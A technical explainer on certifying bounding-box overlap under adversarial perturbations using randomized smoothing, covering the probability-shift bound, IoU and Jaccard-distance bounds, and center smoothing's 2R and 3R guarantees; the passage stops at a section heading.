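# Certified overlap guarantees for bounding boxes and other set-valued outputs by randomized smoothing

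## Object detectors, adversarial perturbations and randomized smoothing

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds objects in an image and marks each one with a rectangle (a bounding box) and a label such as "car" or "pedestrian". Detectors are used in cars, trains, aircraft and hospitals. Like other neural networks, they are vulnerable to very small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels, which can make boxes shift, disappear or appear where there is nothing. A certified overlap guarantee protects against part of this danger. It is a mathematically proven limit on how far a box can move, measured by overlap, under any alteration of a given image up to a stated size.

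Randomized smoothing is one way to obtain such proofs for large networks. It runs a model on many noisy copies of the input and combines the outputs into one. Researchers developed it for classifiers, which output a single label. Most of the theory needed for box guarantees carries over from classifiers, except for a sensible way to combine boxes.

### What a detector returns

In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe a box by the coordinates of two opposite corners, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), with x₁ ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y₂. Each box also has a class label and an objectness score, which rises with the detector's confidence that the box contains an object.

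The list of boxes has no fixed length. A typical detector has far more output heads than an image has objects, and each head is responsible for one box, so a single car may get a dozen nearly identical boxes. Non-maximum suppression removes these duplicates. It first discards every box whose objectness score is below a threshold. It then outputs the highest-scoring box, deletes all the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining boxes until none are left. If two nearly identical boxes on the same car have scores of 0.81 and 0.80, only the first survives. A tiny change to the image that swaps the order of the scores also swaps the surviving box, so the final output can jump even when the network's raw numbers hardly change.

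Some detectors no longer need the suppression step. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most convolutional detectors still use it, but the default version of their model drops it and returns at most 300 detections of six numbers each. An optional dense version, with 8,400 candidates per image, keeps the step and is usually slightly more accurate. The difference matters little for smoothing, which treats everything from the pixels to the final list as one black-box function.

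### Intersection over union and the Jaccard distance

The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

The IoU of two boxes is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. Outside computer vision, this ratio is called the Jaccard index, after Paul Jaccard, who introduced it in 1901 to quantify floral biodiversity, according to *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices* (2026). The Jaccard distance is 1 − IoU, the share of the combined area that belongs to only one of the two regions.

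If a box 10 pixels wide and 10 high is shifted 2 pixels to the right, the original and shifted boxes share 8 × 10 = 80 square pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120. Their IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67, and their Jaccard distance is about 0.33. Shifting the box by a fifth of its width therefore lowers the IoU by a third.

The Jaccard distance is a metric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to B is never more than the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. If a third box is placed another 2 pixels to the right, its distance from the first is 1 − 60/140, or about 0.57, which is below 0.33 + 0.33. *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (Kosub, 2016) gives two short proofs that cover areas as well as counts of elements. It also sets the Jaccard index of two empty sets to 1 by convention, so when a detector returns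 nothing on two inputs, the outputs count as agreeing perfectly.

### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to the input, chosen to make the model fail. For detectors, *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the δ that maximizes some measure of damage among those that have an ℓ2 norm of at most ε and keep every pixel value in its valid range. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. The attacks may erase correct boxes, add false ones or change the labels.

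Small adversarial perturbations can make an ordinary object detector fail almost completely. Lébé and colleagues attacked a standard Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD) on Pascal VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 20 object categories. They measured accuracy by mAP@50, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts a box as correct only if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. The detector scored 78.7 on clean images and between 0.0 and 2.6 under six different attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. The images had 300 × 300 pixels with three colour values each, so an ℓ2 change of 3.0 spread evenly over those 270,000 values would move each by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one and a half of the 255 steps in a normal image file.

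Many defenses are empirical. They hold up against the attacks their designers tried, but stronger attacks have broken many of them. A certificate is a proved bound on how far the output can change under every perturbation within an input radius ε. For a classifier, it guarantees that the label stays the same. For richer outputs, *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) bounds the distance between the clean output and the perturbed one.

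Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe certificates as sound but not complete. A certificate proves that the model is stable at an input, but the model may still be stable where the method fails to produce one. As of July 2026, Lébé and colleagues described certified defenses for object detection as still at an early stage.

### Smoothing a classifier

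Let f be the base model, here an ordinary trained classifier. The smoothed model g is a new classifier that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define as follows. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input x, run f on the result, and ask which label comes out with the highest probability. That label is g(x):

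g(x) = the label c that maximizes P[f(x + η) = c], where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

So g takes a plurality vote over all possible noisy copies. It is not a neural network, and its outputs may differ from those of f. The guarantees hold for g but do not cover f when it is run on its own.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against. With σ = 0.25 on a 224 × 224 colour image, a typical noise vector has an ℓ2 length of about 97, compared with 0.5 or 1 for the perturbations. Informally, smoothing works because the distributions of noisy copies of x and of x + δ overlap so heavily that a vote over one can't come out very differently from a vote over the other. The base model still has to handle noisy images, and Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same noise added.

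### The probability-shift bound

The informal argument has an exact version, and every smoothing guarantee for boxes rests on it. Take any event with a yes-or-no outcome that depends on the noisy input, such as "f returns the label *cat*". Suppose that it happens with probability p under noise at x. Then at every point within ℓ2 distance ε of x, it happens under the same noise with probability at least

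Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(a) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most a. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.841 and Φ(−1) ≈ 0.159. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to the corresponding a. The bound uses Φ⁻¹ to convert p to a value, subtracts the perturbation size divided by σ, and uses Φ to convert the result back to a probability.

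The derivation compares two clouds of points for a fixed perturbation δ, one centered at x and the other at x + δ, both with standard deviation σ. The event corresponds to the set S of inputs for which the answer is yes. We know only that S contains a share p of the first cloud, and we want to find the smallest share of the second cloud it could contain.

At each point z the two clouds have some density, and the ratio of the second to the first works out as

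exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The farther z lies in that direction, the more common it is in the second cloud relative to the first. To build the worst possible S, we therefore add points in order of increasing ratio, starting from the side opposite δ, until the set holds a share p of the first cloud. The result is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

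No set with the same share of the first cloud holds less of the second than the half-space does. If such a set S differs from the half-space, it must leave out some points inside the half-space and include points outside it that have equal total weight in the first cloud. Each point outside has a higher ratio of second-cloud to first-cloud density than each point inside, so the exchange can only raise the share of the second cloud. This is the reasoning behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

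The remaining problem is one-dimensional. The positions of points along δ, measured from x, are normally distributed with mean 0 for the first cloud and mean ‖δ‖ for the second, both with standard deviation σ. The half-space holds a share p of the first cloud when its boundary is at σΦ⁻¹(p). The share of the second cloud below that boundary is Φ((σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This share decreases as ‖δ‖ increases, so replacing ‖δ‖ with ε gives a lower bound for every perturbation of length at most ε.

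For a worked example, let p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and ε/σ = 0.5, so the event still has probability at least Φ(0.78) ≈ 0.78 anywhere within the radius. Other combinations give these lower bounds:

| Probability p at x | ε = 0.5σ | ε = σ | ε = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.403 | 0.228 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 0.783 | 0.611 | 0.236 |
| 0.99 | 0.966 | 0.908 | 0.628 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.862 |

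Applying the result to the opposite event, which has probability 1 − p, gives an upper bound of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ) on the original event's probability within the radius. In the worked example, this bound is about 0.96.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derive the same bound using calculus. They show that when σ = 1, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by no more than the distance the input moves, and the extreme case in their proof is again a half-space. They also show that a limit on the slope of p itself is easier to prove but can never certify a radius above about 0.63σ, even when the classifier's noisy votes are unanimous, whereas the bound with Φ has no such maximum.

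The classifier certificate now takes one more step. Let the top label have probability p_A and the runner-up p_B. The first can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ε/σ), and the second can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ε/σ). The top label keeps its lead as long as ε is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With two labels, p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, this gives R ≈ 0.64. The argument doesn't depend on the architecture of f or its training, so the method works on networks too large for other forms of verification. Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified from the two probabilities alone, since the half-space classifier changes its answer just beyond it. A particular network may be stable far beyond R, but showing that would take more information about the network.

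Adding more noise makes it possible to certify larger radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of images, and both right and certified at radius 0.5 on 49%. To certify more than a few images at radius 3.0, they had to raise σ to 1.0. Plain accuracy then fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at that radius was 12%.

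### Certificates from samples

Computing p exactly for a neural network would mean running the network on every possible noisy copy of the input, so in practice p is estimated. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues uses 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then 100,000 new ones to count how often that label appears. From this count, it calculates a lower confidence limit for p using the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard method for binomial counts. If the label appears 90,000 times, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.897, slightly below the observed frequency of 0.9. The formula for the radius uses this limit in place of p. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains, returning no answer.

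The certificate therefore comes with a failure probability α, the chance that an unusually favorable sample makes the reported radius too large. The common setting is α = 0.001 with 100,000 samples, according to Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. Kumar and Goldstein use 99% confidence for their richer outputs. The confidence applies to the procedure over many runs, and no one can tell from a single certificate whether it is one of the rare bad ones. When the estimate of p is good, the guarantee covers every δ within the radius, with no averaging over perturbations.

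Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, p could still be slightly below 1, so the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ. Sampling is slow as well. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on 2019 hardware. Zargarbashi and colleagues use only 2,000 model runs per input and still consider that too much computation for many uses.

The theorem applies to g, the ideal vote over all noisy copies, but the program that approximates g votes over a finite sample. An attacker who can't change the winner may still be able to make the vote close enough that the program abstains.

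### Why majority vote fails for boxes

Suppose now that f is a detector that always finds the one car in an image. On three noisy copies, the left edge of the box falls at 212.41, 212.87 and 211.96 pixels, and the other three edges vary similarly. 100,000 noisy copies may well produce 100,000 different boxes with one vote each. The probability that f returns any exact box is close to zero, and the probability-shift bound gives an even smaller value. The voting procedure would therefore abstain on practically every image, even though the detector behaves very consistently.

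Rounding box coordinates to whole pixels does not make majority voting work. If each edge lands on its most common pixel in 40% of the noisy copies, independently of the others, all four do so together in only 2.6% of them. A coarser grid would help, unless an edge lies near a grid line and its votes split between two cells. A successful vote would also prove that the box stays identical to the pixel, which is stricter than necessary because a one-pixel shift is harmless for nearly every purpose. Kumar and Goldstein point out that it is not obvious what the goal of robustness should be for structured outputs.

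Chiang and colleagues find two faults with the natural alternative, averaging the boxes. When the noisy outputs fall on two separate objects, the average box may lie between them and contain neither. The provable bound is also very loose, because it depends on the whole range of values that a coordinate could take. Suppose the left edge averages 320 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide. For ε = 0.5σ, the bound allows that average to move anywhere from about 197 to about 443. The bound would be the same even if every noisy copy had put the edge within a pixel of 320, because the average does not show how tightly the outputs cluster. The proof therefore has to allow for a few extreme values that a perturbation could make common.

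The probability-shift bound still applies to boxes, because it requires only a yes-or-no event that happens often, and many events other than exact equality qualify. In center smoothing, Kumar and Goldstein measure distances between whole outputs and use events of the form "this output lies within Jaccard distance r of that one". In median smoothing, Chiang and colleagues bound each number in the output separately, using events such as "the left edge lies below 214 pixels".

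## Certifying the overlap with a fixed reference box

The simplest way to apply the probability-shift bound to boxes is to fix one reference box B in advance. If the base model f returns one box per image, the overlap IoU(f(x + η), B) for each noisy copy x + η is a number between 0 and 1, counted as 0 when f finds nothing. Smoothing theory gives lower bounds on the mean of this number and on the probability that it reaches a chosen threshold, under any perturbation within the input radius ε. Both bounds follow from theorems proved for other outputs, such as classifier confidences. The experiments described below measured those other outputs, so the IoU figures are derived from the theorems rather than measured on boxes.

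### A bound on the mean IoU

Let m be the mean IoU with B over noisy copies of the clean image. For every perturbation of length at most ε, the mean IoU over noisy copies of the perturbed image is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − ε/σ)

This is the probability-shift bound with a mean in place of a probability. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves it for any score with known lower and upper limits, which are 0 and 1 for IoU. If m is 0.9, the mean stays at or above Φ(1.2816 − ε/σ), which is about 0.61 at ε = σ.

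One way to derive the formula starts from the probability p(t) that the IoU is at least t. The mean of a number between 0 and 1 equals the average of p(t) over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. Each "IoU is at least t" is a yes-or-no event, so a perturbation can lower its probability no further than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(t)) − ε/σ). Averaging over the thresholds gives

mean IoU at x + δ ≥ ∫₀¹ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(t)) − ε/σ) dt

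The expression Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) is convex in p. By Jensen's inequality, its average over the values p(t) is therefore at least its value at their average, m, which gives the formula above.

The last step discards information unless p(t) is the same at every threshold, which means that the noisy boxes either match B exactly or miss it entirely. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the loss with a classifier whose score is 0.55 on every noisy copy, so no perturbation can change its mean. A bound that uses only the mean must still allow for a score of 1 on 55% of the noise and 0 on the rest, so it can't rule out a mean below one half once ε exceeds about 0.13σ.

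To fix this, they keep the integral and approximate it with a finite list of thresholds. Even one threshold can help a great deal. If 99% of the noisy boxes have an IoU of at least 0.85 with B, then at ε = σ at least 90.8% of them still do, so the mean is at least 0.85 × 0.908, or about 0.77. Kumar and colleagues certified larger radii for classifier confidence with many thresholds than with the mean alone, both on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and on ImageNet.

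Using many thresholds loosens the bounds, because they must all hold at once. With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, their method lowers each estimated probability by about 0.006. Even if every sampled box passes a threshold, the lower bound is therefore only 0.994. With a single threshold chosen in advance, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound would be 0.9999.

### A bound on how often the IoU reaches a threshold

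Often the exact overlap matters less than whether it reaches some threshold τ, such as the 0.5 used in mAP@50. The probability-shift bound then applies directly to the event "IoU with B is at least τ". If this event has probability p = 0.99 on the clean image, its probability at ε = 2σ is at least Φ(2.3263 − 2), or about 0.63. The guaranteed probability stays above one half for every ε below σΦ⁻¹(p), here about 2.33σ. The figures are slightly lower when p is estimated from samples. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy boxes meet the threshold, the 99.9% lower confidence limit on p is about 0.989, and the guaranteed probability at 2σ is 0.61.

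A lower bound on the mean IoU gives only a weak bound on the share of noisy boxes that reach a given IoU. A mean of 0.9 implies only that at least 80% of the noisy boxes reach 0.5, since the other 20% could all lie just below it. If the guaranteed mean falls to 0.61, the implied share falls to 22%.

### The returned box and the reference box

Both bounds describe the whole collection of noisy boxes, but a smoothed model has to return one box. Suppose B is 10 pixels wide. On 90% of noisy copies f returns B, and on the other 10% it returns a box of the same size 100 pixels to the right. The mean IoU with B is 0.9, but the average of the noisy boxes lies 10 pixels to the right of B and doesn't overlap it.

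The event bound has a similar gap. If the model returned its output on one randomly chosen noisy copy of the input, a bound of 0.63 would guarantee a 63% chance of sufficient overlap, which is weak protection for a single decision. A guarantee for one returned box needs a further argument that relates the noisy outputs to each other, such as the one used in center smoothing.

The other limitation is that B must be known. On a labeled test set, researchers can use the ground-truth boxes as B, compute both bounds, and report how many objects stay well covered. A deployed detector has no ground truth. It could use the base model's box on the incoming image as B, but the bounds would then measure agreement with that box, whether or not it surrounds a real object. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, raise the related objection that earlier certificates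 for numerical outputs measure stability around the true value or the base model's output, although the deployed model is the smoothed one. Simply moving the reference to the smoothed prediction breaks the proof, because that prediction is estimated from random samples.

### Trajectories within a safety threshold

*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies a threshold event for software that predicts where pedestrians will walk. The software takes the recent paths of a pedestrian and the people nearby, in 8 steps of 0.4 seconds, and predicts the pedestrian's next 12 steps. Instead of IoU, the paper uses the average distance between the predicted and true positions, and it counts a prediction as safe if this error is at most s.

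Zhang and colleagues tested models that can give many different predictions for the same input, so they certify either that the best of 20 predictions is safe or that all predictions are. If the chosen event has probability at least p > ½ under noise, it remains more likely than not within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). The radius limits the combined change to everyone's path. If an attacker alters four people's paths equally, each path can change by at most half the radius.

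The theorem doesn't cover the path that their program returns. In the best-of-20 version, the program groups the predictions from all noisy copies into 20 clusters, takes the most central path of each, and returns the one closest to the true future. It issues a certificate only if this path is safe on the clean input. Under a perturbation, the proof guarantees only that most noisy copies would still give at least one safe prediction among their 20. Picking the path requires knowing the true future, so the procedure can be used for evaluation but can't run in a vehicle.

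The main experiment used 500 samples from two datasets, with 10,000 noisy copies each and 99.9% confidence. On ETH/UCY, which records pedestrians in metres, the threshold s was 2 metres. This was roughly seven to ten times the average errors of the four unsmoothed models, which ranged from 0.21 to 0.29 metres. The certified share of samples fell slowly as the radius grew, then dropped sharply at the limit set by σ and the number of noisy copies. At σ = 1.0, smoothing raised MemoNet's error from 0.21 to 0.59 metres but lowered Trajectron++'s from 0.29 to 0.26. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gains to the clustering, which removes stray predictions.

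Certifying all predictions was harder for some models. In one hotel scene with σ = 0.3 and 1,000 noisy copies, Trajectron++ had a certified radius of 0.73 at every threshold from 2 to 5 metres, close to the maximum possible with 1,000 samples. AgentFormer had no certificate at 2 metres, a radius of 0.25 at 3 metres and 0.70 at 5 metres. These certificates may not cover every prediction, because the program accepts a noisy copy once it can conclude with confidence that at least 99% of the copy's predictions are safe.

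The same procedure would work for boxes if the event were "IoU with the true box is at least τ". The results suggest that a high τ would greatly reduce the certified radius of some detectors.

### Cosine similarity to a clean feature

For some outputs, a bound on the mean does cover what the smoothed model returns. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) work with image encoders in *Feature-Space Smoothing*. An image encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. They scale each vector to length 1 and compare vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite directions. The reference is the base encoder's vector for the clean image, so no ground truth is needed. The smoothed encoder returns the average vector over noisy copies of the image.

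Let S be the mean of (1 + cosine)/2 over noisy copies of the clean image, a score between 0 and 1. The cosine between the smoothed encoder's vector for the perturbed image and the clean reference is then at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

as long as this is positive. With S = 0.9, the bound is about 0.57 at ε = 0.5σ and 0.22 at ε = σ.

The proof applies the mean bound to the score. Then, because the cosine of two unit vectors is their inner product, which is linear, the average inner product with the reference equals the inner product of the average vector with the reference. The average vector has length at most 1, so rescaling it to length 1 can't reduce a positive inner product. IoU isn't linear, as the example of the box 100 pixels away shows, so the argument doesn't work for boxes.

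Xia and colleagues tested three encoders on 2,500 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each, and counted how often they could certify a cosine above 0.5. For the widely used encoder CLIP at σ = 0.5, they could certify 2.6% of images at ε = 0.25. Adding a denoiser before the encoder and a small correcting network after it, with the encoder unchanged, raised that share to 94.3% and the average certified radius from 0.101 to 0.455. These bounds are conservative. At ε = 0.75 they covered fewer than 1% of images for the improved CLIP, yet at ε = 1 the stronger of two attacks failed to push the cosine to 0.5 or below on any image tested.

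### Adding the variance and the gradient

The mean-only bound assumes the worst about how the noisy outputs spread, so measuring the spread should tighten it. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) already uses the variance as well as the mean to bound a classifier's expected score. Zhang and Frank extend the idea to models that output a number. If the output has variance C over noisy copies of the clean input, a perturbation of length ε can change its mean by at most

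√C · √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1)

The change in the mean is the covariance between the output and the ratio of the two noise densities. A covariance is at most the product of the two variables' standard deviations, and the second square root is the standard deviation of that ratio.

Zhang and Frank also use the gradient of the smoothed output, which measures how fast the mean changes for very small perturbations. If its length is G, the limit becomes

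√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ²) + εG

These formulas give the following lower bounds on the mean IoU with a fixed box. The detector is hypothetical, and the figures ignore sampling error.

| Known about the noisy boxes | ε = 0.5σ | ε = σ | ε = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU is 0.9 | 0.783 | 0.611 | 0.236 |
| 99% have an IoU of at least 0.85 | 0.821 | 0.771 | 0.534 |
| Mean is 0.9, standard deviation is 0.05 | 0.873 | 0.834 | 0.534 |
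| Same, and the gradient is zero | 0.891 | 0.858 | 0.548 |

The variance helps most when the noisy boxes agree closely. If the mean IoU is 0.9, the standard deviation can be at most 0.3, which happens when every box is either perfect or a complete miss. The variance then adds nothing to the mean-only bound. The variance formula also weakens quickly at large radii. At ε = 2.5σ it allows a drop of more than 1 and so guarantees nothing, while the threshold in the second row still guarantees a mean of about 0.37.

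Zhang and Frank measured the benefit of the gradient on two tasks, with 100 images each. They compared a bound computed from the mean, the variance and the output's known range with one that also used the gradient. For predicting the rotation of handwritten digits to within 10 degrees, the gradient raised the average certified radius from 0.090 to 0.210. For estimating a person's age from a photograph to within 6 years, it raised the average radius from 1.651 to 2.152.

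They also compared both with α-smoothing, which discards the most extreme noisy outputs and averages the rest. α-smoothing reached 0.120 on the digits and 0.817 on the ages, where it gave no certificate for 59 of the 100 photographs. Its certificate does concern the value returned. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) extends this approach with a lower bound on the probability that the trimmed average falls in an accepted region.

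For the higher-order certificates, Zhang and Frank's confidence intervals for the variance and gradient are exact only in the limit of many samples. When they tested 100 digits, attacks within the certified radius broke the 10-degree limit for two digits, which they attribute to estimation error. For most of the others, the smallest successful attack they found was two to five times the certified radius.

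The variance also tightens the loose bound on averaged box coordinates. In the earlier example, the left edge averaged 320 pixels in a 640-pixel image, and the bound from the mean alone allowed a shift of about 123 pixels at ε = 0.5σ. Suppose all 100,000 noisy copies put the edge within a pixel of 320. Then, with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.007% of all possible noisy outputs lie farther away, so the standard deviation is at most about 2.8 pixels and the average edge can move by at most 1.5 pixels. This derived guarantee covers the average box itself and needs no reference box. The variance helps little when the noisy boxes split evenly between two objects. If the objects are 200 pixels apart, the standard deviation is 100 pixels, and the bound allows the average edge to move by 53 pixels.

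## Center smoothing: why outputs for nearby inputs must overlap

In center smoothing, the smoothed model returns a box close to at least half of the noisy boxes. The certificate limits how far this box can move and needs no reference box. The proof uses the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance and the fact that two groups that together hold more than 100% of the noisy outputs must share a member.

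### Why the Jaccard distance obeys the triangle inequality

If we drop points uniformly at random on an image until one lands in region A or region B, that point is equally likely to be anywhere in their combined area. It therefore lies in both regions with probability area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B), which is their IoU.

Let the "first point" of a region be the first dropped point that lands in it. A and B have the same first point exactly when the point that ended the search lies in both regions, because if it lies in only one of them, the other region's first point comes later. The Jaccard distance is therefore the probability that A and B have different first points.

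We can use the same sequence of points for A, B and a third region C. Whenever A and B have different first points, the first point of C can match at most one of them. The probability that A and B have different first points is therefore at most the probability that A and C do plus the probability that C and B do, which is the triangle inequality.

Programmers use the same idea to compare large sets quickly. In minwise hashing, a random function gives each element a number, and the program compares the lowest-numbered element of each set. The probability that these two elements match equals the sets' Jaccard index, as *ProbMinHash* (2019) explains. In *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, Charikar (2002) studied similarity measures that equal the probability of such a match. For any of these measures, one minus the similarity must be a metric, a criterion that *The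 Distortion of Locality Sensitive Hashing* (2017) credits to Charikar.

Older proofs compare areas directly. According to *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices*, Levandowsky and Winter gave an early one in 1971 by splitting three sets into the seven regions of a Venn diagram, and Gilbert soon shortened it. Write |A| for the area of A, T for the union of all three regions, and A △ C for the part that belongs to exactly one of A and C. The distance from A to C is |A △ C| / |A ∪ C|, and replacing the denominator by the larger |T| can only lower it. So

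d(A, C) + d(C, B) ≥ (|A △ C| + |C △ B|) / |T|

In the same way, d(A, B) is at most (|T| − |A ∩ B|) / |T|. It remains to check that every point of T outside A ∩ B lies in A △ C or C △ B. If such a point is in C, it is missing from A or B, and if it is not in C, it must be in A or B. In either case, it lies in at least one of the two symmetric differences.

Kosub's proof uses only the identity |A ∪ B| + |A ∩ B| = |A| + |B| and the fact that enlarging a region never reduces its size. The triangle inequality therefore still holds if some pixels count for more than others, for example because they show a pedestrian's head. It can fail if size is capped. If the cap is 1 and A and B are disjoint regions of size 1, their union also has size 1. The union is then at distance 0 from both A and B, although A and B are at distance 1 from each other.

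Empty outputs also fit if we give the empty region the label "none" instead of a first point. Two empty regions then always agree, which matches the convention that their IoU is 1, and an empty region is at distance 1 from any box. Kumar and Goldstein count the overlap as zero when the detector returns no box. If that rule also covered two empty outputs, an image without objects could never get a useful certificate.

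The triangle inequality can't be tightened in general, even for boxes. Suppose three boxes of equal height cover the horizontal intervals [0, 0.9], [0, 1] and [0.1, 1]. The second has an IoU of 0.9 with each of the others. The first and third share a length of 0.8 and together cover a length of 1, so their IoU is 0.8. The distance between them (1 − IoU) is therefore 0.2, which is exactly the sum of their distances of 0.1 from the second box.

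### The smoothed output and the 2R theorem

Kumar and Goldstein define the smoothed output for any type of output with a distance function d. A ball of radius r around an output z contains all outputs within distance r of z. Around a box 100 pixels wide, the Jaccard ball of radius 0.1 includes every box of the same size shifted sideways by up to about 5 pixels. The smoothed model finds the smallest ball that holds at least half of the base model's outputs on noisy copies of x, and returns that ball's center, written f̄(x). If several balls tie, it may return the center of any of them.

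Up to half of the noisy outputs can lie anywhere without affecting the center, as long as they do not form a smaller ball of their own.

The theorem concerns a radius R with the following property. For every input x′ within distance ε of x, the ball of radius R around the clean output f̄(x) holds more than half of the noisy outputs at x′. Then, for every such x′,

d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ 2R

The proof takes any x′ within the input radius and compares two balls there.

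1. The smallest ball that holds at least half of the noisy outputs at x′ has its center at f̄(x′). Let r′ be its radius.
2. The ball of radius R around f̄(x) holds more than half of the same outputs.
3. Together the two balls hold more than 100% of the outputs, so at least one output y lies in both.
4. By the triangle inequality, the distance from f̄(x) to f̄(x′) is at most the distance from f̄(x) to y plus the distance from y to f̄(x′), which is at most R + r′.
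5. The ball around f̄(x) itself holds at least half of the outputs at x′, so the smallest such ball can't be larger. Hence r′ ≤ R, and the total is at most 2R.

(In Kumar and Goldstein's printed proof, the last step refers to the noisy outputs at x, but the argument uses those at x′.)

The probability-shift bound determines R. If a ball around f̄(x) contains a share p of the outputs for noisy copies of x, it contains at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) of the outputs for noisy copies of x′. This share exceeds one half when p is greater than Φ(ε/σ). R is therefore the distance from the returned box f̄(x) that covers just over 69.1% of the boxes for noisy copies of x when ε = 0.5σ, 84.1% when ε = σ, and 97.7% when ε = 2σ. R can be measured on the clean image without trying any perturbations.

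### Why the practical bound is 3R

Finding the exact center is hard. A program has only a sample of noisy outputs, and it must find the smallest ball that holds half of them, with a center that need not be in the sample. For general distances this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

Kumar and Goldstein use a simple substitute. For each sampled output, their program computes the median of its distances to all the outputs in the sample, including itself. It then returns the output with the smallest median. A sample of n outputs requires computing on the order of n² distances.

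The median distance of the returned output is at most twice the radius of the smallest ball that holds half of the sample. Suppose that ball has radius r. Any two outputs inside it are at most 2r apart, because each is within r of the center. Each output in the ball is therefore within 2r of half the sample, so its median distance is at most 2r. The program returns the output with the smallest median distance in the whole sample, so that distance is also at most 2r.

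This argument works with any output in the best ball, so the program doesn't need to try every output. For large outputs such as images, Kumar and Goldstein draw only about 30 candidates. Each has at least a 50% chance of lying in the best ball, so the probability that none of them does is at most about one in a billion.

The factor of two enters the proof at x′. Let z be the program's output for x, with R measured from z. At x′, the program returns z′, and a ball around z′ may need a radius of up to 2R to hold half of the noisy outputs there. This ball still meets the ball of radius R around z, so z and z′ are at most R + 2R = 3R apart. The certified distance is D = 3R, except for small corrections for the finite sample.

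Consider a detector that always returns a box 100 pixels wide, which noise shifts sideways by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. If only boxes of this size can be centers and the unshifted box is the one returned, center smoothing gives these guarantees:

| Input radius | Share of noisy boxes within R | R | IoU guaranteed by 2R | IoU guaranteed by 3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
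| ε = 0.5σ | 69.1% | 0.040 | 0.920 | 0.880 |
| ε = σ | 84.1% | 0.055 | 0.890 | 0.835 |
| ε = 2σ | 97.7% | 0.087 | 0.826 | 0.739 |
| ε = 3σ | 99.9% | 0.120 | 0.759 | 0.639 |

### How tightly the noisy boxes must agree

A Jaccard distance is never more than 1, so the certificate guarantees nothing once R reaches 1/3. Guaranteeing an IoU of 0.5 requires an R of at most 1/6, and guaranteeing 0.9 requires at most 1/30. If the noisy boxes differ only by a sideways shift, that shift must be less than 20% of the box's width for any guarantee, at most 9% for an IoU of 0.5 and at most 1.7% for 0.9. In Kumar and Goldstein's face-detection experiment, the certified distance stayed below 0.2 at ε = 2σ, so R was below 0.067.

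Missed objects damage the certificate more than shifted boxes do. When the detector returns nothing on a noisy copy, its output is at distance 1 from every box. For ε = σ, the certificate fails once the detector misses the object on about 16% of the noisy copies, even if the boxes on all the others are identical. For ε = 2σ, the limit is about 2.3%. A base model that can't find objects in noisy images will get no certificates, however accurate it is on clean ones.

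### Where the factor of three is lost

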